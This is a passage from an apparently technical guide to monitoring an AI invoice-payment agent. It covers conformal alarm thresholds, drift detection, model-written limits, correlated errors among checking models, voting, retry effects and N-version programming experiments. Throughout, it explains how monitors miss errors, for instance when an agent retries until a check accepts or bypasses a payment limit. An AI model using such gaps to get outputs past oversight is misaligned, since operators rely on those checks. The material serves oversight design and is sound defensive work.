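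This takes a lot of past data. With 199 past results, no p-value can be below 0.005. In a batch of 1,000 with a $q$ of 20%, the procedure therefore flags either at least 25 results or none. With 1,999 past results, it can flag as few as three.

Limiting misses in the same way requires a collection of past errors. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies the conformal method twice to single steps of language-model agents, once with past correct steps and once with past faulty ones, to limit both kinds of mistake. If the two groups have similar scores, some new steps could belong to either and will need another check. The limit on misses also assumes that new errors resemble old ones, which is less likely when a supplier changes its invoice layout or the operator changes the model.

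### How false alarms add up

For a flawless run of $m$ independent steps, each with a false alarm rate of $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

If each step has a 1% false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, a correct 50-step run has about a 39% chance of at least one. Using several limits on the same step also raises the rate. Six independent limits with a false alarm rate of 1% each would flag about 6% of correct results. If false alarms tend to occur together, fewer runs will have any, but those runs will have more of them.

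To keep the figure for 50 steps at 5%, the operator would have to lower the per-step rate to about 0.1%, which requires about 1,000 past correct results under the conformal rule. The rule may also not be valid for steps, because the 40th step of a run may look quite unlike the second. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a method that decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. The paper notes that a conformal guarantee would require exchangeable steps and that the method doesn't check for this.

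A better approach is to treat each run as one unit. The operator takes the highest score from each past successful run and applies the conformal rule to those scores. If a new successful run resembles the past ones, it then has at most a 5% chance of raising any alarm, however many steps it has. Nineteen past runs are enough to set this threshold, though more would make it steadier.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, set thresholds this way for a monitor that updates an agent's risk of failure after every step. They allowed alarms on 10% of successful runs. On new runs from four collections of agent tasks, the false alarm rate averaged between 7% and 13%, depending on the task and on how far ahead the monitor had to predict. Detection rates averaged between 56% and 93%. On τ²-Bench, one of the four collections, all 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded the 10% limit.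 This can happen because the rule holds only on average over possible sets of past runs, so an operator should measure the false alarm rate after setting the threshold.

A single threshold for the whole run can be too loose at the start. For example, if the score is the number of tokens used so far, a total that is normal at the fifth step would be alarming at the first, but a single threshold would allow it at both. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by AI models, describes a threshold that changes over time. It follows the average score of past successful runs at each step, with more room where those scores varied more. The conformal rule then sets the threshold's overall height so that a successful run has the chosen probability of staying below it at every step.

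### Errors inside the range

The table uses an invoice for €1,240, made up of €1,180 for a part and €60 for shipping, to compare three checks on several possible errors. The amount check uses the original limits of €300 and €2,000, and the account check compares the bank account with the company's record for the supplier named on the invoice.

| Error | Amount in range | Lines sum to total | Account matches |
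|---|---|---|---|
| Total recorded as €12,400 | Alarm | Alarm | Passes |
| Total recorded as €1,420 | Passes | Alarm | Passes |
| Comma dropped from every figure | Alarm | Passes | Passes |
| Right amount, wrong supplier's account | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| Right payment made twice | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The amount check catches the extra zero but misses the swapped digits, because €1,420 is an ordinary amount for this supplier. Narrower limits wouldn't help, since any range that accepts the supplier's normal invoices will include many wrong amounts. The check also doesn't verify who receives the money. The system needs a record of invoices already paid to catch the second payment.

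Simple statistical limits can do very badly on real data. In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), limits based on the spread of the middle half of the values scored zero on eight of nine datasets and 0.27 on the ninth. Rules written by a language model scored between 0.59 and 1.00 on the same datasets. Part of the gap probably comes from errors such as misspelt names and missing entries, which the limits miss because they only detect extreme numbers.

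A rare but correct value causes the opposite problem. If this supplier services the company's machines once a year for €9,000, that invoice will raise an alarm every time. The conformal rule allows this because it limits the false alarm rate across all correct invoices, not for each type. An overall rate of 5% can mean almost 0% for routine orders and 100% for the annual service. The operator can set separate limits for service invoices, but there may be only a few past invoices to base them on.

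### Drift and small errors in one direction

Over time, correct results may stop resembling earlier ones. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one collection and applied it to emails from another, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target.

Some drift is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the predictions should remain reliable, because the system learned from many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. A much older group of patients or a new microbe could make the predictions wrong. A standard test for change raises an alarm in all three cases. *WATCH* first gives more weight to past cases that resemble new ones, and raises an alarm only if this adjustment fails to account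 for the change.

For the invoice agent, smaller and more frequent orders would be a harmless change, but a new invoice layout could be harmful even if the amounts stay within their usual range.

Recalculating the limits from recent results keeps them up to date, but it can also hide errors. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that shifted values enter the comparison set and soon look typical. If the agent starts adding a little too much to each payment, its errors will gradually widen the range. Comparing new results with a fixed set of past ones avoids this, but someone then has to decide when a real price rise justifies a new set.

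A fixed range also misses small errors that add up in the same direction. An agent that overpays by €15 on each of 200 invoices loses €3,000 while every payment stays within the range. A method called CUSUM can catch such errors by keeping a running total of deviations. Suppose the operator subtracts the purchase-order amount from each payment, takes off a €5 allowance and adds the remainder to a total that can't fall below zero. Each €15 error then raises the total by €10, so it reaches an alarm level of €100 on the tenth invoice.

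CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and its usual guarantee covers only how long that takes on average. Liu and colleagues use a stricter method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. For each new result, $u$ is the share of the fixed past results at or below it, which averages about one half if nothing has changed. A bet of size $b$ multiplies the gambler's money by

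$$1+b\left(u-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Without a change, the gambler can't expect to gain. The check raises an alarm when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 units for an $\alpha$ of 5%. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the check runs. If every new invoice lies at the 70th percentile of the old ones, a constant bet of 1 grows the money by 20% each time, and it passes 20 units on the 17th invoice. This can happen even if none of those invoices is near a limit. The full method also makes a small deduction from each bet, because the past results give only an estimate of the true percentiles.

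Earlier versions of the betting method were slow to detect late changes because the gambler had already lost money on pointless bets. Liu and colleagues' version reserves some money for bets that start later. When a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal results, this version detected it two to five times faster.

### Limits written by a model

Writing limits for every supplier and every kind of step is tedious, so an operator may ask a language model to do it. The model may misread the task in the same way as the agent. Suppose it drops the decimal comma from all of the supplier's past invoices and sets its limits from a mistaken range of €40,000 to €150,000. The agent's incorrect €84,000 would pass, and a correct €840 would raise an alarm. This is much like a shared error in a comparison check, although the second model never did the agent's step.

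In recent experiments, models wrote useful checks but had trouble with some kinds of error. Glock and colleagues had three open-weight models write rules from rows known to contain errors, then discarded rules that failed to run or missed the error they were based on. Before the second filter, the average F1 score was 0.66. The score was 0.87 for unwanted extra text in a field but 0.40 for contradictions between fields, such as a postcode that doesn't match the city. Telling the model which column was wrong and what type of error it contained raised F1 by 0.33 on average compared with showing it only the faulty row.

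When no false alarms were allowed, the final rules caught at least half of the faulty rows in four of five datasets. Glock and colleagues appear to have chosen the rules using the same data they tested them on, so results on new data may be worse.

Testing rules against past records helps them catch many more violations. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 write rules about which values can occur together. When the models wrote the rules in a single call, the rules caught 44% of violations in held-out data. In the full procedure, a program ran each rule on all the available records and returned counterexamples, and the model could revise the rule up to three times. The rules then caught 97% of violations for GPT-5.6 Luna and 96% for Claude Sonnet 5. The full procedure also gave the models three rounds to look for rules, so the testing may not explain the whole gain.

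Testing a range against past records can't reveal a mistake in the records themselves. Zhao and colleagues say such a test establishes "empirical consistency, not semantic correctness". If the agent filled the company's database and dropped every decimal comma, a rule requiring amounts between €40,000 and €150,000 could fit the data perfectly even though every amount was 100 times too high. The operator should therefore test model-written limits against something the agent didn't produce, such as bank statements or signed purchase orders, and have a person read the limits before they control any payments.

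## What probability theory says about agreement and retries

A comparison check misses an error when both models make the same one. How often this happens depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap. Similar arithmetic shows what a third or ninth model adds. It also shows why an agent that retries a step until a check accepts the result can release more errors than one that stops after the first try.

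### Two models and one possible mistake

The simplest case is a step with only one possible wrong answer, such as deciding whether an invoice matches its purchase order. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the error rates of two models, and let FA be the false agreement rate, which in this case is the share of steps on which both are wrong.

Define $E_1$ as 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $E_2$ in the same way for the second. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is FA. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or $FA - p_1p_2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$, gives the error correlation $\rho$. Solving for FA,

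$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for models that judge whether statements are true. In that paper, FA is the share of false statements that both models accept.

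FA can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both models can't be wrong more often than the better one is. Disagreement therefore exposes this share of the better model's errors:

$$1-\frac{FA}{\min(p_1,p_2)}.$$

Suppose the agent's model is wrong on 5% of steps and the second model on 10%. Over 1,000 steps, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation | Both wrong (missed) | Only the agent wrong (caught) | Only the second model wrong (false alarm) | Agent's errors exposed |
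|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 95 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 51% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here, because the second model makes twice as many errors as the first, so at least half of its errors occur where the first model is right. At the highest possible correlation, the check raises 50 alarms, all of them false. Alarms fall from 140 to 50 as missed errors rise from 5 to 50, so an operator who sees fewer disagreements can't conclude that the models are making fewer mistakes.

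The share of errors exposed also depends on which model is the agent. If the agent is the model with the 10% error rate, the better model exposes 95% of the agent's errors at a correlation of 0, 75% at 0.3 and 50% at the maximum.

Choosing the second model for low correlation alone can also make the check worse. If an agent is wrong on 5% of steps, a second model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.3 would expose about 66% of the agent's errors. A model with a correlation of 0.1 and an error rate of 20% would expose about 63% and raise many more false alarms.

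Calculating FA requires steps with known answers. Without them, Gorbett and colleagues can establish a minimum for FA by asking models about opposite statements, such as "the total includes shipping" and "the total excludes shipping". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true one, which proves a false agreement rate of at least 6% without anyone checking the facts. The other 4 look the same as correct agreement. If models rarely contradict themselves, the minimum will be close to zero even when they share many errors.

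### Many ways to be wrong

When a step, such as extracting an amount, has many possible wrong answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. The formula then gives the rate at which both are wrong, but the check misses only the cases in which their wrong answers match.

Suppose 60% of each model's wrong amounts come from a dropped comma, 30% come from a missing shipping charge, and the rest are all different. If the two models' kinds of mistake are unrelated, two wrong answers match with a probability of $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.45$. At a correlation of 0.3, the check then exposes 78% of the agent's errors instead of 51%. Even at the maximum correlation, it exposes 55%.

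Those figures are probably optimistic, because the invoice affects which mistake a model makes. A total printed as 840,00 can lead both models to drop the comma, and putting a shipping charge on a separate page can lead both to overlook it.

### Why separately made systems fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that writing programs separately isn't enough to make them fail independently, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The designers of N-version programming had hoped that separate work would be enough.

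They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the share of those programs that fail on it, which amounts to the difficulty of that input. If two programs are independent random draws, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the squared average. The variance can't be negative, so they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result intuitively: one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

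Suppose an agent's models fail half the time on the hardest 10% of steps and 1% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is 5.9%, so independent failures would coincide on 0.35% of steps. The actual figure is

$$0.1\times0.5^2 + 0.9\times0.01^2 = 2.5\%,$$

about seven times as high. In terms of the earlier formula, this is an error correlation of 0.39, even though the two models fail independently on any given step.

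Nearly all joint failures come from the hard steps. If those steps have only one possible wrong answer, both models are right 25% of the time and both are wrong 25% of the time, so the answers they agree on are right only half the time. On the easy steps, the answers they agree on are almost always correct. An operator who can recognise hard steps, such as reading badly scanned invoices, should therefore use a different check on them.

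The gap can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and two programs fail together 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how concentrated failures affect majority votes among programs that each fail on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. With five programs, voting reduced the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders under independence. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

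These figures are averages over all the pairs or groups that someone might draw, so a particular pair could have no failures in common. Language models could also do worse than the probability model predicts, because it assumes that they fail independently once the input is fixed. Two language models that learned the same mistake from the same text would break that assumption.

### Systems that find different inputs hard

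Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs made by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If method A tends to produce failures where method B doesn't, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

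In the example above, suppose each of two models still has a hardest 10% of steps, but not necessarily the same ones.

| Share of one model's hard steps that are also hard for the other | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.51% | 7.2 times |
| Half | 1.31% | 3.8 times |
| One tenth | 0.35% | the same |
| None | 0.11% | 0.3 times |

The error rates are the same in every row. Chance would produce an overlap of one tenth, since a tenth of the steps are hard.

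Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They think the covariance is probably positive, though smaller than if both programs came from the same method. Accuracy can also matter more than diversity. Even if a second method tends to fail on different inputs, it may still fail so often on the first method's hard inputs that two programs made by the first method would do better. For a majority vote among three programs, mixing methods can be worse than using one method, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

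### Larger panels

The usual argument for adding more models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. If independent voters are each right more than half the time on a question with two answers, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.9% with nine.

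Correlation takes away most of this gain. If each vote has variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ votes has variance $v(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. The average of $n$ independent votes would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to panels of language models. At a correlation of 0.4, close to the value Kohli measured in one test, three models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes and nine are equivalent to 2.1. As the panel grows, the number of independent votes approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand models would be equivalent to less than 2.5. The formula assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated.

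The effective number of votes always rises when a model joins, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that the majority's accuracy can fall if some inputs cause more than half of the possible programs to fail. Suppose each voter is wrong 60% of the time on the hardest 10% of steps and 1% of the time on the rest. One voter is wrong on 6.9% of all steps and a majority of three on 6.5%, but a majority of nine is wrong on 7.3%. The extra votes make a wrong majority less likely on the easy steps, where errors are already rare, but more likely on the hard ones. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches 10%. Voting therefore isn't guaranteed to help even when the average error rate is well below 50%, although it does help on average if no input has a failure rate above 50%.

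### Choosing an answer and detecting an error

A weighted vote or a program that picks the most suitable model might do better than a simple majority, but the accuracy of any such method is limited. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, defines $\beta$ as the share of steps on which all the models in a group are wrong. A method that must choose one of the models' answers can't be right on those steps, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$. Combining models can therefore improve on the best model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus $\beta$. Chen notes that this limit was known long before language models.

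For two models, the formula for FA gives $\beta$ from their error rates and correlation. Chen points out that for three or more, pairwise correlations no longer determine $\beta$. For example, suppose three models each get 10 of 100 steps wrong, and every pair has two wrong steps in common. All three models could get the same two steps wrong, or each pair could have its own two.

| Over 100 steps | All three fail on the same two | Each pair fails on a different two |
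|---|---|---|
| Every model wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Highest accuracy from choosing an answer | 98% | 100% |
| Steps with a disagreement | 24 | 24 |

When the pairs fail on different steps, the best possible choice does better and a majority vote does worse, although the error rates, pairwise correlations and number of disagreements are identical.

Chen also models groups in which every model fails on some inputs. If all models fail together on 2% of steps and each fails independently on 8% of the others, two models are both wrong on 2.6% of steps and three are all wrong on 2.05%. Adding more models cannot bring this rate below 2%, but a standard statistical model fitted only to the error rates and pairwise correlations would wrongly predict that it falls towards zero. It is safer to run all the models on steps with known answers and count how often they all fail. This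 takes a large sample, because even if they never all fail in 300 steps, the shared failure rate $\beta$ could be as high as about 1%.

This ceiling applies to choosing an answer, and detecting an error is often easier. In the case where each pair fails on its own two steps, at least one model is always right, so an alarm on any disagreement would catch every error, including the six that a majority vote would release. When all the models are wrong but give different amounts, choosing among them can't help, but their disagreement still raises an alarm. A person can then read the invoice and supply the correct amount, which none of the models gave, so models and a person together can exceed Chen's ceiling.

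The drawback is that a person has to review many alarms. If two models make uncorrelated errors at rates of 5% and 10%, always choosing the correct one when they disagree would give 99.5% accuracy. A system that can't tell which model is right might follow the better one and stay at 95%. To reach 99.5%, a person would have to correctly settle the 140 disagreements expected in every 1,000 steps.

### A simple check that might be perfect

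We can't calculate the probability that two complex systems both fail by multiplying their failure rates, because we don't know the covariance of their difficulties. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way around this for a complex system paired with a very simple one. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut the reactor down.

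Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails when needed. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup always fails when the complex system does. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular occasion. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the pair's failure rate is at most

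$$p_A \times p_B.$$

The argument has three main premises: a perfect backup must catch every failure that matters, its perfection must not vary from case to case, and the two systems must not share a fault that defeats both. A second language model can't plausibly meet the first premise, because nobody expects it to be right on every possible invoice.

Whether a range check meets it depends on the failure. If the failure is paying a wrong amount, the limits of €300 and €2,000 are certainly imperfect, since they let €780 through. Then $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is the agent's failure rate. But if the failure is a payment above $50,000 leaving the account, a few lines of code in front of the payment system could stop every one. Suppose the agent attempts such a payment on one invoice in 1,000, and the operator puts the chance of a flaw in those lines at 1%. The bound is then one in 100,000.

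This assumes that the check receives the amount that will be paid and that the agent can't bypass it. If the agent labels a payment in euros as dollars and the check relies on that label, both will be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby account for such shared faults by adding a probability $C$, which makes the bound approximately $C + p_Ap_B$. With the figures above and a $C$ of one in 100,000, the total is two in 100,000. Improving the agent or the check would then at most halve the risk.

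The probabilities themselves are also uncertain. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule for this that amounts to multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$ can be at least 85% sure that the pair's failure rate is below one in 100 million.

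Perfect code can still apply a bad limit. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The code met its specification, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

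Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking conditions that the safety of the whole system depends on. For the invoice agent, one such condition is that total payments against a purchase order never exceed its value. If the order records are correct and include shipping, this rule would stop the $92,400 payment and the duplicate payment, which all three checks in the earlier table missed. It would still allow an underpayment of €780.

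### Retrying until a check accepts

So far each model has had one attempt. Agents often retry when a check rejects a result, which gives a wrong answer more chances to get through. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt is right, $w$ the share of wrong answers the check passes and $r$ the share of right answers it passes. One attempt releases a wrong answer with probability $(1-a)w$ and a right one with probability $ar$. If attempts are independent and the agent never gives up, it eventually releases something, and the probability that it is wrong is

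$$\frac{(1-a)w}{(1-a)w+ar}.$$

Suppose a model gets a hard step right only 5% of the time, and a check passes 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Wrong answer released | Right answer released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 4.8% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 10.0% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 14.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlimited | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

In every row, about 86% of the released answers are wrong. Retrying doesn't change that share, but it releases mostly wrong answers on steps that would otherwise have gone to a person. On an easy step that the model gets right 95% of the time, unlimited retries are nearly harmless. They raise the chance of releasing a right answer from 90% to 98%, and the chance of releasing a wrong one only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

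When some steps are easy and others are hard, answers accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. If 90% of steps are easy and 10% are hard in this sense, about 5% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. This rises to 22% on the second attempt and 63% on the third, because most of the easy steps have finished by then.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, an early study of this effect in programming, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write up to 200 programs per task until one passed a limited set of tests. They then used a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others.

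Weaker models also had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some of them, even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The same limit would apply to any check that accepts some wrong answers, since more attempts don't improve the accuracy of the answers it accepts on a given task.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one and counted an unsolved task as 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The study covers only short programming tasks with tests written by people, and those tests never rejected a correct program.

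Later work, including the study by Lu and colleagues, has looked at language models as the check. The choice of check could matter a lot. Zhou's recomputing reviewer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while the commit-first reviewer accepted 1.2%. If both accepted 95% of right answers, and the agent got a step right 5% of the time, unlimited retries would release a wrong answer 93% of the time with the recomputing reviewer and 19% of the time with the commit-first one.

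The 19% figure depends on the reviewer being equally likely to accept a wrong answer on every step, which is usually not true of a comparison check. If the second model has already answered and the agent retries until it matches, the agent can only release the second model's answer. The check rejects every mistake if that answer is the correct €840, but if it is €84,000, the check rejects €840 each time until the agent drops the comma. If the agent is wrong on 5% of steps and the second model on 10%, and their errors are independent, a single comparison passes shared errors on at most 0.5% of steps. Unlimited retries could raise this to 10%, the second model's error rate.

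Repeated rejections are also evidence that a step is hard. In the mixture above, hard steps are 10% of all steps but 88% of those the check rejects twice. An operator might therefore allow one retry and send the step to a person after a second rejection.

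## Experiments with independently written programs

The probability models explain why separately made systems fail together, but not how often they do. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured this by having many people write the same program separately, running every version on the same inputs and comparing the outputs with known correct answers. Knight and Leveson pointed out that two earlier experiments had assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could have overlooked shared errors. Some later experiments ran both kinds of check on the same programs, which allows a comparison of what each one catches.

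### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In the best-known experiment, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to take up to 100 radar points, test 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It had to produce 241 yes-or-no results for each input.

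The students worked alone. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The students also received a function for comparing calculated numbers, to keep rounding differences (the consistent comparison problem) from looking like failures.

The 27 finished programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per program.

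If the programs had failed independently, these individual failure counts imply that two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often. To rule out chance, Knight and Leveson calculated

$$z=\frac{K-nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}},$$

where $K$ is the observed number of coincident failures, $n$ the number of inputs and $P$ the probability of a coincident failure under independence. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51. In 704 of the 1,255 cases at least three programs failed, and in two cases eight did.

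The published counts suggest that a comparison check would still have worked well on average. Across all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on an average of about 13 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. Comparing a program with a randomly chosen second one would have exposed about 98% of its failures. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been 99.95%. The 98% figure is somewhat inflated because one poor program produced half of all the failures and mostly failed alone.

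Some pairs of programs failed together much more often. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on those inputs, so a majority vote among the three would have failed on all 71.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

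Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested two reasons why so many faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, so a larger share of the remaining faults are shared. If so, testing an agent's answers before comparing them would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to go undetected when the answers are compared.

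### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment was not a fair test of N-version programming. They argued that its student programmers had written casual classroom programs, that 200 tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered each objection in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

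The critics' main evidence was a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. The team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical. Later tests found five more faults, again including one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, and the UCLA papers reported no test of independence. Knight and Leveson also noted that identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults found later than of those found earlier. This fits the idea that shared faults survive testing, although five faults are too few to establish it.

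The complaint about quality was weak, because the 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though that experiment may have used unusually hard inputs. The critics also thought the anti-missile task was too small for the programs to differ much, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's was longer because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

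Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, so a majority that fail in different ways shouldn't count as a system failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has still failed. The distinction made no difference to their data, because recounting the votes separately for each of the 241 results gave the same outcome. It matters more for a comparison check, because their reply is right about an aircraft that has to keep flying, but an invoice agent can hold the payment and ask a person.

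The best answer to the complaint about methods is a NASA experiment described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. David Eckhardt of NASA led a group, including Kelly, that studied 20 programs written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson report that these programs also did not fail independently. But nobody had compared careful and casual development on the same task, so the experiments can't show how much a better process would reduce the overlap in failures.

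Voting still helped in both experiments. In the 1986 data, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million for one program to about 40 for a majority of three. If the programs had failed independently, the majority's rate would have been about one in a million. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%.

Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the limit of one failure in a billion hours that regulators apply to critical aircraft systems. They did not conclude that the method doesn't work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so coincident failures could be far too frequent for an aircraft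 and still never appear in a test.

An invoice agent doesn't have this problem, because its errors are much more common. If two models are both wrong on the same 0.5% of steps, a sample of 5,000 steps with known answers should include about 25 such steps, which is enough to measure the rate.

### Self-checks and voting on the same programs

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) used eight of the anti-missile programs to compare voting with self-checks, which are tests that programmers insert into a program to detect its errors as it runs. A range check is a simple kind of self-check. The researchers assigned three programmers to each program, 24 in all. The programmers read the specification and the code and could add any number of checks anywhere in the program.

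On a new set of random inputs, self-checks and voting revealed the same number of faults, but not the same faults. Self-checks could examine intermediate values, while voting compared only the final results. This let self-checks reveal some faults that voting among all the programs had missed over a million inputs. This is a reason to check the invoice agent's extracted amount as well as its final payment.

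If a self-check caught a fault, it caught every failure that the fault caused. A vote might catch only some of those failures, because it also depends on whether the other programs are right on that input.

But the programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some put potentially useful checks in places where they couldn't detect the error, and many checks raised false alarms. An operator can't assume that a set of limits will work well just because it looks reasonable.

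Self-checks did less well in a later experiment. *An empirical evaluation of six methods to detect faults in software* reports results for five of eight programs from an earlier comparison. Voting found the most faults, followed by testing, formal code inspection, self-checks, code reading and automatic analysis of how data moves through the program. Voting, testing and inspection mostly found different types of fault.

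Together, these experiments support using both checks on an important step, because each can find faults that the other misses. They don't show which is better. That seems to depend on who writes the self-checks and which faults the programs contain.

### Programs from an online contest

All of these experiments used at most a few dozen programs, written for one or a few tasks. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used a much larger collection from the Online Judge, a website where people submit solutions to programming problems and learn only whether they are right or wrong. The collection held more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems at the time, and van der Meulen used it to study program diversity and run-time checks, which test a program's results as it runs.

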